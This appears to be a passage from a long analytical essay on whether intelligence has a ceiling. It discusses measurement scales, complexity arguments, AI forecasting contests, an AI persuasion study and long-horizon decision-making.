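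Elsewhere in the same paper, Guinn says that making a better move 5% of the time, and never a worse one, would bring a winning percentage of 60 to 70%, which is a lead of 70 to 147 Elo points. If every doubling had this effect, seven doublings would multiply the odds by between 17 and nearly 400. The real gain was probably well below this, because some of the changed moves were surely neutral or harmful. But a constant 5% is compatible with almost any gain in strength, from none to a huge one. To measure the gain, Guinn would have had to let the searches play each other.

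### From chess to self-improvement

Felten uses the chess record to question whether self-improvement would lead to an explosion. Perhaps designing a better machine is like chess, and exponential improvements in the designer bring only linear improvements in its designs. If the rate at which intelligence grows is proportional to the logarithm of intelligence, then

dI/dt = log I

and after a long time T, intelligence has grown roughly in proportion to T log T, hardly faster than a straight line. Starting from 10, I takes about 24 units of time to reach 100 and another 147 to reach 1,000. There is no ceiling here, but nothing that anyone would call an explosion either. Felten admits that nobody knows whether machine design works this way. He finds it very plausible, and thinks that people who predict an explosion have to show otherwise.

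His equation depends on the scale as much as the chess graph does. Let S be a machine's strength on the odds scale, and let R = log S be its rating. Felten's premise is that a machine's performance as a designer is proportional to log S. If this sets how many units of *strength* it adds per year, the result is his equation, and growth is slow. If it sets how many *rating points* it adds per year, the equation becomes

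dR/dt = R

and the rating itself grows exponentially. The odds grow faster than any exponential. Both versions say that exponential improvements in the designer bring linear improvements in its performance, yet one is barely growth at all and the other is an explosion.

Chess doesn't settle which equation is right. Programmers have added rating points at a fairly steady pace, which looks more like the second equation, but they were also getting much faster computers from an industry unrelated to chess. A program's skill at chess also doesn't help anyone write a better program, so the record contains no feedback loop, and evidence about the loop has to come from AI research.

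Ord shows that a quantity goes to infinity in finite time if and only if its logarithm does. Similarly, a finite limit on an Elo rating corresponds to a finite limit on the odds. Choosing between Elo and odds can therefore make a curve look explosive or dull, but it cannot create a singularity or remove a ceiling, though other changes of scale can do both.

### How a bounded scale can reach infinity

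Hutter's measure of intelligence, which he developed with the AI researcher Shane Legg, runs from zero to one. It averages an agent's performance over every environment that a computer program could describe:

Υ = sum over all environments of 2^(−K) × V

V is the total reward the agent can expect in an environment, scaled so that it never exceeds one. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. An environment with a 10-bit description counts about a thousand times as much as one with a 20-bit description. This weighting is a mathematical form of Ockham's razor, the principle of preferring simple explanations.

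AIXI is the agent with the highest possible score. It considers every program that could have produced what it has observed, gives shorter programs more weight, and chooses the action with the greatest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, because there are infinitely many such programs and no general way to tell which will ever produce an answer.

To show how little the upper limit settles, Hutter imagines a chess program whose intelligence at time t is simply t, with perfect play at 1. It improves steadily and reaches the top after one unit of time. Now measure the same program by 1/(1 − I):

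| Time | Intelligence I | 1/(1 − I) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 0.999 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 1 | infinite |

On the new scale, the program passes through a mathematical singularity, though nothing about its play has changed. Hutter prefers the original scale for chess, where a rise of 0.001 seems a tiny improvement wherever it occurs. But if I is the share of moves a player gets right, the second column, 1/(1 − I), is the average number of moves from one mistake to the next. Going from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point of accuracy, but in fifty-move games it means a mistake every twenty games instead of every two.

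For intelligence in general, the weights make the score even harder to interpret. An environment that takes a thousand bits to describe has a weight of about 10^−301, so two agents could score almost the same and still differ enormously on such tasks. Some difficult environments get much more weight, because short programs can produce complicated worlds, as the rules of chess do.

This is part of why Hutter cannot say where humans stand. He notes that behaviour once called irrational often turns out to be sensible given the person's real goals, so humans might already be close to optimal at achieving their goals. In that case, machines with vast computing power but senses and limbs no better than ours would be more intelligent than people without being incomprehensible to them. Hutter doubts that humans are that close to optimal. To find out, someone would have to estimate human performance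 across infinitely many environments, and the result would still depend on how they weighted those environments.

### When a test of AI reaches 100%

Ord applies the same reasoning to measurements of AI. Engineers often judge a machine by its average time between failures. If a system is equally likely to fail at any moment, its chance of completing an hour's work depends on that average as follows.

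| Average time between failures | Chance of completing one hour |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 37% |
| 10 hours | 90.5% |
| 100 hours | 99.0% |
| 1,000 hours | 99.9% |
| never fails | 100% |

A graph of the first column could rise to infinity at some date, while a graph of the second would show only a system becoming fully reliable, which is possible for a machine at a limited task. Ord compares this with what physicists call a *coordinate singularity*, an infinity that comes from how people describe something and disappears when they describe it differently.

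The *time horizon*, a widely used measure of AI progress from the research organisation METR, has this property. METR estimates the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a system completes half the time. Ord says this is somewhat like an average time between failures. METR's tasks go up to only 16 hours, so it cannot measure much longer horizons. But even an infinite horizon would mean only that a system could do tasks of that kind, at any length, without fail. The system might still learn slowly from new experience or lack creativity, and another system might solve harder problems with much less computation.

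Scores on a fixed list of questions can similarly reach a ceiling. Imagine a test of 50 very hard mathematics problems. The best AI system solves two one year, for a score of 4%, and 49 the next, for 98%.

The ratio of solved to unsolved problems has risen from 1:24 to 49:1, more than a thousandfold. After that, the score can rise by only two points, however much better at mathematics AI systems become. The graph therefore flattens near its ceiling, as the logistic equation predicts, but the ceiling is only the end of a 50-question list, and mathematicians have many other questions. Real tests of image recognition behave somewhat like this. A reader of Felten's Princeton CITP post pointed out that progress on many of them seems to slow at high scores, when only the harder cases remain.

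A faulty answer key can mislead people too. If the key is wrong for five of the 50 problems, a perfect mathematician scores only 90%. A system that levelled off at that score would seem to be failing one problem in ten even though it was making no mistakes. Before inferring a limit on intelligence from flat benchmark scores, people need to check whether higher scores were possible.

### The argument from computational complexity

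Some critics argue for a ceiling that would exist on any scale. The AI researcher Toby Walsh, in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, includes it among six arguments against runaway growth in intelligence. The work needed to solve some problems grows so quickly with their size that even exponential improvements in computers make little difference. No amount of computing power can solve others, such as deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop.

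The standard example is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a list of cities. With the best methods known to work in every case, each extra city roughly doubles the time needed for an exact answer. A computer a million times faster can therefore handle only about 20 more cities, since 2^20 is about a million. The gain is logarithmic, as it is for Guinn's forecast horizon, but here chaos is not involved. If the work grew with the square of the number of cities instead, the faster computer could handle a thousand times as many.

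Walsh acknowledges that these results mostly concern exact answers to the hardest cases, whereas AI systems usually rely on rules of thumb that work well enough. But he argues that the quality of such shortcuts has limits too, so some kinds of problem will be too hard for even a superhuman intelligence. He still expected AI to surpass the human level within 30 or 40 years. He sees no reason to think humans are close to any limit, and little reason to think the limits must be far above us. He also acknowledges that "exponential" growth in intelligence is linear on a logarithmic scale.

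Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, replies to all six arguments, though he had made very similar arguments himself two years earlier. He says that undecidable problems will stay undecidable, but that a superintelligence doesn't have to solve them, and that there are plenty of solvable problems at every level of difficulty. He is less convincing when he suggests that quantum computers or undiscovered kinds of machine could avoid most of the other limits. Computer scientists generally don't expect quantum computers to quickly solve every case of problems like the travelling salesman problem.

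Yampolskiy also answers Walsh's claim that self-improvement might add up to very little. Walsh observes that if each generation of AI gains half as much as the one before, the total can never exceed twice the starting level. Yampolskiy replies that the terms of the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … also shrink towards zero, but their sum grows without limit. He is right, but the sum takes more than 12,000 terms to pass 10, so the example gives no reason to expect a fast rise.

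Gwern's reply is more thorough because he first writes out the steps that critics usually leave unstated. The critics assume that most tasks that matter belong to the hard classes, and that agents can solve hard problems only when they are small, so the most intelligent agent can solve only slightly larger ones than its rivals. They also assume that solving slightly larger problems brings only slightly greater rewards, and that these make little difference in the long run. Gwern accepts that the conclusion follows if all of this is true, but disputes nearly every step.

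He first questions whether the tasks are really so hard. Researchers have found provably shortest routes through as many as 85,900 cities, because real maps are far easier than the worst case. They have also found a route through 1,904,711 places worldwide that is within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length. People can often change the task too, for example by painting lines on a warehouse floor for a robot with poor vision to follow.

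Gwern also argues that two agents can face the same law of growth and perform very differently. Complexity theory deliberately ignores how fast a particular machine runs and how well its program is written. Speed can improve by several orders of magnitude, and an agent can also acquire more computers. He cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's remark that machines wouldn't need perfect solutions to defeat humanity, only better shortcuts than the ones humans got from evolution. Gwern thinks small advantages can be decisive in competition and accumulate over time.

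He uses brains as an example of severely diminishing returns that still have large consequences. A mouse has about 71 million neurons, a cat 760 million and a human 86 billion. The cat does not seem eleven times as good as the mouse at anything, and by some measures people may not be very far above other mammals. Yet humans have reshaped the planet. This is suggestive, but as with every other comparison of this kind, there is no agreed scale for measuring how much intelligence each neuron added.

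Chess is a good reply to the strong version of the complexity argument, which holds that problems too large to search keep machines close to human ability. No computer can search all possible chess games, but engines overtook the best players without coming near a complete search. The number of possible games prevented perfect play, but human players were never close to perfect, so engines could surpass them without it.

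Existing programs have found a route around the world that no superintelligence could shorten by as much as 0.05%. The problem's complexity has so far kept anyone from proving which route is the shortest for that map, and there may be enormous room to improve on present methods of proof. That improvement might be all a mathematician cares about, but a delivery company would care only about the distance.

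## Forecasting and persuasion: how much room human affairs leave above the best people

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that trained people are already close to the limit at forecasting political events and at persuasion. If they are right, a superintelligence could be only slightly better than those people at two skills it would need to outmanoeuvre humans. However, nobody can measure these limits as directly as the limits for chess endings or weather forecasts.

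### What Narayanan and Kapoor predict

*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, accepts that machines are far better than people at chess because of their speed, but expects few real tasks to be like chess. It argues that many other tasks have a high rate of error that no amount of skill could remove, because events are random. This limits how well anyone can do them, and the essay says that "human performance is essentially near that limit".

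Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at "persuading people to act against their own self-interest". They include teams and people with simple automated tools in the comparison, which sets a higher bar than a single expert working alone. They admit that the predictions are not quite precise, because it isn't clear how much to allow for minor human weaknesses such as overconfidence or impatience.

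The blogger Scott Alexander objected that there is no reason to expect evolution on the African savanna to have made humans as good at forecasting as anything could be. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, replied that he had misread them. They count tools and training as part of human ability, so their claim doesn't depend on the limits of the brain. They also don't think the irreducible error is fixed. Better polls reduce it, and AI-assisted research on forecasting might too. But they deny that huge amounts of computation would make forecasts much better, because they think trained teams with fairly simple tools can extract almost all the predictive information in the available data.

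They have not withdrawn the claim. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (July 2026), Narayanan defended the wider framework as correct unless something like recursive self-improvement causes a sharp break.

The guide makes the claim easier to believe but less informative about the ceiling. If the irreducible error falls whenever data or methods improve, people could be close to today's limit but far from the limit for a forecaster with better data.

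### The error that skill cannot remove

Forecasters usually measure their errors with the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0. Someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25.

Suppose that, given everything a forecaster could know, each of a hundred events has a 70% chance of happening. The best forecast for each is 70%. About seventy of the events happen, and each adds (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. The other thirty each add (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49. The average is

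0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21

This forecaster is perfectly calibrated, meaning that things given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time, and still scores well above zero. No other forecast would do better on average. Saying 80% every time would score 0.22, and saying 100% would score 0.30. In general, if the chance is q and the forecaster says p, the expected score is

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first term is the irreducible error. The second is the part that a better forecaster could remove.

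The chance q depends on what the forecaster can find out. The table shows the lowest average score anyone could expect on the same series of two-candidate elections, given different information.

| Information | Best forecast for the favourite | Lowest expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about either candidate | 50% | 0.25 |
| Polls that pick the winner 70% of the time | 70% | 0.21 |
| Polls that pick the winner 90% of the time | 90% | 0.09 |
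| The final count | 100% | 0 |

A forecaster who says 50% in every row is well calibrated, but gets further from the floor as the polls improve. Good calibration is therefore not evidence that a forecaster has used all the available information.

Similar scores among the best forecasters also don't show that the floor is near, because forecasters who read the same news and reason in the same way can easily share a mistake. Suppose the polls justify a forecast of 90%, but two forecasters distrust them and say 55% and 57%. They score about 0.213 and 0.199, so the gap between them is only 0.014, but both are more than 0.1 above the floor.

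Because the score squares each error, a small gap in scores can reflect a useful difference in accuracy. Being ten percentage points off the true probability adds only 0.01 to a forecast's score on average. But if a prediction market sells a contract for 60 cents that pays a dollar when an event happens, and the real chance is 70%, a trader who knows this makes 17% on average. So whether a machine "meaningfully" outperforms people depends on the scale, as it does in chess.

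### How good people are

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about twenty years collecting predictions from 284 people who commented or gave advice on politics and economics for a living. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that they did little better than someone who gave every outcome the same probability. About 15% of the events they called impossible happened, and about a quarter of those they called certain did not. When they predicted about five years ahead, their accuracy was close to chance.

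Tetlock also tried simple rules, such as assuming that recent trends would continue, and these did at least as well as the experts. More careful statistical models did much better. Politics was therefore predictable enough to forecast better than the experts did, even from information that was already public.

Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, then led the Good Judgment Project, which took part in a forecasting tournament that an American intelligence agency ran from 2011 to 2015. Thousands of volunteers forecast events that were mostly less than a year away. After the first year, the project put the top 2% into teams and called them superforecasters. According to Tetlock and Dan Gardner's *Superforecasting* (2015), they had averaged a Brier score of 0.25 in that first year, against 0.37 for everyone else. Those scores use Brier's original scale,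 which runs up to 2 because it counts both the event and its opposite. On the scale used above, they would be about 0.125 and 0.185.

Superforecasters mostly kept up their high scores after being selected for them, even though a group picked this way is partly lucky and should slip back. Their lead grew in later years, and around 70% kept their superforecaster status from one year to the next. A 2015 paper by Mellers and colleagues, described in Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, found that superforecasters could distinguish events that would happen from those that wouldn't as well 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead.

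That is a fivefold difference in range between people with similar brains who were reading the same public news. In terms of the earlier argument about chaos, ordinary forecasters still had a lot of predictable structure left to find. A tutorial that took about an hour to read also improved accuracy by roughly 10% over a year. These results don't show how much room for improvement remains above the superforecasters, but they do show that a skilled and well-educated group can look as if it has reached the limit when it hasn't.

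The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein had long disagreed about how far to trust experts' intuition. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they set out when it deserves trust. The environment has to contain regular patterns, and the expert needs enough practice and feedback to learn them. Firefighters and nurses often have both, but people who pick individual shares or make long-term political forecasts don't, so their confidence is weak evidence that they are right.

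Kahneman and Klein also explain why simple formulas often beat people where patterns are weak, so this supports Narayanan and Kapoor less than it first appears. A formula applies a slightly useful clue the same way every time, whereas people get distracted or change their minds. An irregular environment therefore keeps everyone's scores low but still leaves a consistent machine with an advantage, though it may be small.

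### Why individual lives are hard to predict

The Fragile Families Challenge tested how well machine learning could predict what happens in people's lives. Matthew Salganik, Ian Lundberg and colleagues reported the results in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020). The data came from a study that had followed more than 4,000 American families since the birth of a child. Entrants received nearly 13,000 variables collected up to age nine, and 160 teams submitted valid predictions of six outcomes at age fifteen, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted.

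The organisers scored them by

R² = 1 − (squared error of the predictions) / (squared error from predicting the average)

A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than guessing the average for everyone. The best entries reached only about 0.2 for school grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. They barely beat a simple model with four variables. The teams' predictions were also much closer to one another than to the actual outcomes.

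As with the two election forecasters, this agreement has more than one possible explanation. The data may contain little else that would improve predictions, or the teams may all have had too few families to learn subtle patterns from. In the second case, the same variables from a million families would have allowed better predictions.

In *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024), Lundberg, Rachel Brown-Weinstock and colleagues investigated why life outcomes are hard to predict, partly by interviewing forty of the surveyed families. They separate irreducible error from *learning error*, which comes from having too few examples or a poor method. The interviews revealed many sources of irreducible error, such as events after the data ended and important circumstances the survey hadn't asked about. The researchers expect many life outcomes to stay unpredictable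 even with large datasets and complex algorithms.

Some outcomes are easier to predict with richer records. Germans Savcisens and colleagues (2024), in *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives*, trained a model on detailed Danish registers covering the country's whole population. In a group where half the people had died within four years and half had survived, the model was right about 78% of the time. Early death and school grades are different problems, so this doesn't prove that the American teams lacked data, but it is another case where the floor depends on what somebody has recorded.

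These studies are good evidence that intelligence cannot make up for missing information when predicting a person's future. They are weaker evidence about how much room there is above the best people, because nobody asked experienced teachers or social workers to make the same predictions. If they had scored close to zero, even a score of 0.2 would be a real lead.

### Machines in forecasting tournaments

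AI systems have recently caught up with many of the best human forecasters, but the contests measure different things. Some test whether an AI can beat individual forecasters, and others test whether it can match the combined judgement of a group, which is usually harder because individual errors partly cancel.

| Contest | Who the AI systems faced | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, second quarter of 2025 | A team of professional forecasters | Professionals clearly ahead |
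| Metaculus Cup, spring 2026 | Individual entrants | Humans first and second, an AI third |
| ForecastBench, July 2026 | The median superforecaster forecast, from 2024 | Best AI systems statistically tied |
| Metaculus Cup, summer 2026 | Individual entrants | AI systems first, second and fifth |

The contest in the first row is the closest to what Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind, because it set a team of bots against a team of professionals. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports the bots' scores for the four quarters from the third quarter of 2024 to the second of 2025 as −11.3, −8.9, −17.7 and −20.0. A negative score means that the bots did worse than the professionals. A score of −20 means, roughly, that where the professionals gave the actual outcome a 60% chance, the bots gave it 49%. The scores are too uncertain to show that the gap was growing, but it clearly wasn't closing quickly.

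Metaculus (2026), the forecasting platform that runs these contests, reported that its professionals were still ahead of every AI model in February 2026. It projected that AI would pass the platform's *community prediction*, which combines all its users' forecasts, in April 2026, and the professionals by mid-2027. The first date seems to have been a little early, since Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, describes the best general-purpose model in May as approaching the community prediction. Startups get better results by putting such models inside programs that guide them through research, and Metaculus had estimated that this gain equalled about nine months of AI progress. From these figures, Alexander estimated in July that the best systems would score about 31 on Metaculus's scale, compared with 36 for the best professionals.

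The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench has two types of question. Dataset questions come automatically from regularly updated statistics, such as economic series, share prices and counts of armed conflict. Market questions come from prediction platforms and more often concern one-off events. In the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025), superforecasters were ahead of every model, with a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.081.

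AI systems caught up with superforecasters on dataset questions in May 2026. In July, the organisers announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters overall. The best system, from a company called Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the answers of several models. If it were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, chance would produce a gap like the one observed about 41% of the time. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was 14 to 16%, which is rather weaker evidence of a tie. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no AI from a named team had done before.

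The institute acknowledges a serious weakness in these comparisons. Superforecasters last made forecasts for ForecastBench in 2024, so the AI systems are answering different questions, and the scores can be compared only after a statistical adjustment. A new round with superforecasters was due in autumn 2026. Good Judgment, the company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the AI systems were being compared with human forecasts from a single point in the past. The company has an obvious interest in the result, but the objection is sound. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, it adds that when so many systems enter, one will eventually outscore the superforecasters by luck.

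The results on market questions are especially uncertain. *The copier line*, an analysis of ForecastBench's code and results as of August 2026, points out that the superforecasters' score on these rests on only 57 questions but counts for as much as their score on 521 dataset questions. If two forecasters' squared errors typically differ by 0.15 on a question, chance alone could easily shift the average difference over 57 questions by 0.02, which is about the lead superforecasters had in the spring. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* puts them at 80.3 and the nearest AI at 75.8 on a 0-to-100 index, equivalent to Brier scores of about 0.039 and 0.059.

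An AI could also do fairly well on market questions by copying the market. According to *The copier line*, ForecastBench measures how hard a market question is by the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts are due. A system that reports the current price repeats the view of a crowd of people (and by now many bots). Matching superforecasters this way is useful, but it isn't evidence of better judgement.

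The Metaculus Cup is a live contest, so it doesn't depend on old human forecasts. Once a season, entrants answer about fifty questions, such as whether an American state or an EU country would restrict the building of data centres. On 5 September 2026, an AI won for the first time. Hindustan Times reports that other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, and humans came third and fourth. According to Alexander, Metaculus's users had given a bot a 15% chance of winning that season.

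Luck has a large effect on rankings in a contest of fifty questions. The AI that came third in the spring had fallen to about fortieth by the middle of the summer contest, and only two of the spring's top-ten humans were in the top ten again. Winning the Cup also only requires beating individual people, so it doesn't show that an AI can beat the community prediction or a team of professionals. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the AI startups, calls such wins "more like exhibition results" than strict head-to-head tests. Still, bots would be unlikely to take three of the top five places if they were much worse than the best people.

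The forecasting half of Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction still holds, though by a smaller margin than a year ago. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical response, says both halves have already been falsified or soon will be. That is premature for forecasting, because the evidence supports rough equality between AI and the best people, and the prediction fails only if AI clearly surpasses trained teams.

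### Where the forecasting ceiling might be

Alexander considers forecasting a good test of whether there is something special about the human level. If AI matches the best forecasters and then levels off, Narayanan and Kapoor may be right about other skills too. If it keeps improving, they are probably wrong about several. He expects a good indication within a year and a clear answer within two.

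AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* expects AI to get slightly ahead of the best human forecasters and then stop improving. Its author and some colleagues once compared prediction markets with polls and very simple statistical models on American football, baseball and film revenues, and found the markets only slightly better. He thinks most things people want to predict are like next month's weather, where neither people nor the AI systems he expects in the next couple of years can do much better than a simple rule. In his view forecasting is the exception, and most other tasks have far more headroom. If he is right, a plateau in forecasting would be almost no evidence of one in mathematics or programming.

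His examples are all fairly well-studied contests with plenty of past results, so a simple model can do well on them. Extra work may help more on one-off political questions. Telling the Future describes an AI that read election results in Amharic from Ethiopian government documents for one Metaculus question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. The AI can do in half an hour what would take the author a week. Its reading gives the forecaster more information, which lowers the floor in the Brier formula rather than removing error at a fixed level of information. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that a human team could use the same AI for the reading, and many top forecasters already do.

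Prediction markets provide more evidence, though it is biased because a few traders among many are bound to win big by luck. The developer of one AI forecaster turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a large American market. He told Alexander that he couldn't repeat it, because his AI had already taken most of the easy money. But if his profit came mostly from skill, some prices must have been far from the best available forecast. Such prices could still be rare, since a trader can search hundreds of markets for them, while a forecaster on ForecastBench has to answer whatever questions come up.

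The contests also leave out many of the forecasts that matter most for decisions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* discusses conditional questions, such as how adopting a policy would change the crime rate. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested these about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions. Experts there still thought the systems were behind the best superforecasters. An AI could therefore match people at predicting events but be worse than them at predicting the effects of its own actions.

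### Persuasion

Persuasion differs from forecasting because the persuader tries to change an outcome instead of predicting it. The limit here is the largest change of mind anyone could produce in a given conversation. The best evidence on how close people are to that limit comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and nearly 19,000 conversations.

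In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation with either a person or an AI, without being told which, and rated the proposal again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

Prizes of £250 to £1,000 for the top four in each skilled group gave the human persuaders a strong reason to try hard. One group consisted of the best tenth from a tournament with 1,154 entrants. Another consisted of 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions, who chose the topics and were paid to research them for about eight hours.

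| Persuaders | Average shift towards the proposal, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of the persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI systems | about 12.9 |

The AI systems also did better at winning over opponents. Among people who initially opposed the proposal, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up in favour, compared with 24 to 34% for the different groups of humans.

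Forty-three of the debaters spent eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at each point in their old conversations. This coaching narrowed the gap, but the AI still led by 4.1 points in the same experiment. No individual human had an estimated effect above the AI's average, and the highest human estimate was 9.9.

Similar scores among people don't imply a nearby ceiling. The estimated differences in skill between individual debaters were close to zero, yet the AI was one and a half times as persuasive as they were. Before this experiment, someone could reasonably have taken the debaters' similar scores as a sign that they had reached the limit of what a text conversation could do.

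The AI's lead over the coached debaters seems to come from speed. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a reply of 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead disappeared, and the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across all the groups, human and AI, persuasiveness closely tracked the number of these claims. Whether the claims were true mattered much less. Participants' sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what the partner said was false.

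This result partly supports both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor said that human slowness is irrelevant in most areas, but it mattered here. Sentence for sentence, though, the AI was no better than the best-prepared people. In Bostrom's terms, the AI showed a speed advantage but not a quality advantage. The restricted AI might have done better with instructions designed for short messages, so the tie doesn't prove that a quality advantage is impossible.

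In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with an unrelated chat, talking to a canvasser increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and talking to the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

Most of these effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect among those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers could no longer detect an effect on donations. The participants were also paid volunteers who talked to strangers by text. A friend, or a politician in the same room, might be more persuasive than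 any of the humans in the experiment. And people outside a paid survey rarely spend 14 minutes on a political argument with a stranger.

The policy experiments are strong evidence against the general claim that skilled people are near the limit of persuasion. They don't test the prediction as Narayanan and Kapoor worded it, because participants give up nothing by changing their opinion about a policy. The donation experiment comes closer, because participants could have kept the money. But Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to a similar test in their essay, an earlier study in which AI systems tried to persuade people to give a £20 bonus to charity. They argued that people often give to charity willingly, so such results don't show whether an AI could persuade someone to do something dangerous.

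That is a fair reading of the prediction, but it makes the prediction much narrower than the claim about irreducible error. The prediction is also difficult to test, because no ethics committee would approve an experiment that tried to persuade people to seriously harm themselves. Evidence is more likely to come from fraud, where criminals already persuade some victims to hand over their savings. The prediction would be wrong if AI systems began to succeed much more often than the best human swindlers with similar victims.

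## Whether acting well requires predicting far ahead

Guinn infers a limit on what an intelligent being can achieve from a limit on what it can predict. This inference needs an argument, because some tasks can be done well without predicting far ahead. A cyclist cannot predict which way the bicycle will lean a minute from now, but stays upright by correcting each wobble as it comes. A low limit on prediction would therefore keep machines close to human achievement only in work that depends on seeing far ahead. Barak and Edelman think leading a company or a country is such work. Their version of the argument is stronger than Guinn's because they don't extend it to intelligence as a whole.

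### The adviser and the chief executive

Barak and Edelman classify goals by how soon anyone can judge the result. They call designing a bridge or writing software short-term, because an engineer can test the design or the software on its own merits. Choosing shares to hold for a week is also short-term by this definition. Raising a company's value over a decade is long-term, because nobody can confidently judge a ten-year strategy until the company has carried it out.

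They accept, for the sake of argument, that an AI system could far surpass people in many fields and have long-term goals. They ask whether such a system would beat people who use AI systems with only short-term goals. They imagine two competing firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and another where AI does every job.

In the first firm, an AI adviser simulates the effects of a decision and makes suggestions, but the human decides. The adviser has to give a reason that the human can check, such as that selling a product at a loss will gain market share. An AI chief executive might have no such reason. Its strategy could resemble a chess engine's decision to sacrifice its queen, which only an enormous tree of moves and replies can justify. The firm would benefit only if it followed the strategy blindly to the end.

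Barak and Edelman see little or no evidence that strategies that rely on predicting far ahead work outside games. They argue that, because of chaos, the best forecaster does no better over long horizons than someone using a simple rule of thumb. They therefore expect an AI engineer to do much better than an unaided human one, but an AI chief executive to have a much smaller advantage over a human, if any.

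They also think that AI systems would be hard to train for long-term work. If the reward comes only at the end of a long series of actions, and each action might lead to a dead end, useful feedback becomes exponentially rarer as the series gets longer. If each action has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end, 37% of attempts get through a hundred actions, but only about one in 23,000 gets through a thousand.

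### What the Swedish scores show

Their evidence about human leaders comes from the Swedish army's entrance examinations, which included a cognitive test. Dal Bó and colleagues compared the average scores of men who went into different occupations.

| Occupation | Average score, in standard deviations above the mean | Annual earnings, in thousands of kronor |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 1.2 | 640 |
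| Economists | 1.0 | 530 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 568 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802 |
| Chief executives, 25 to 249 employees | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Mayors | 0.6 | 679 |
| Chief executives, 10 to 24 employees | 0.4 | 675 |

A score 0.85 standard deviations above the mean is higher than the scores of about 80% of men, and a score 1.2 standard deviations above is higher than those of about 88%. Large firms pay their chief executives three times what doctors earn, so they have a strong reason to choose well. Barak and Edelman argue that if fast information processing were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1%, around three standard deviations above the mean.

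The table supports them less than it seems to. Running a bigger company means coordinating more people, which is part of what they mean by a long horizon, yet chief executives' scores rise with the size of the firm. An average well below the top also doesn't show that more intelligence would be useless. Suppose success as a chief executive depends equally on ten unrelated traits, one of which is intelligence. The best 1% of candidates would then average only 0.84 standard deviations above the mean in intelligence, almost exactly the figure for large firms, even though each extra point of intelligence would help them as much as the one before. AI Impacts similarly suggests that firms may have to trade some intelligence for another quality, such as charisma.

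AI Impacts also disputes that reaching the best possible performance takes less skill over long horizons, because it is difficult to work out good rules of thumb and when to use them. It argues instead that chaos reduces the improvement each extra unit of intelligence brings. Human leaders could then still be well below the best possible performance, whereas they might already have reached it if doing so were easy. AI Impacts concludes that an AI strategist's lead over people with AI tools may be smaller than one might expect, but that Barak and Edelman haven't shown it to be close to zero.

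Readers of Barak and Edelman's essay raised other objections. One pointed out that an AI needs only one long-term scheme that works, so Barak and Edelman would have to show that every such scheme fails. Another said that scientists pursue long-term goals too. For example, the mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem about three-dimensional shapes, but the outline's usefulness was far from obvious until Grigori Perelman turned it into a proof.

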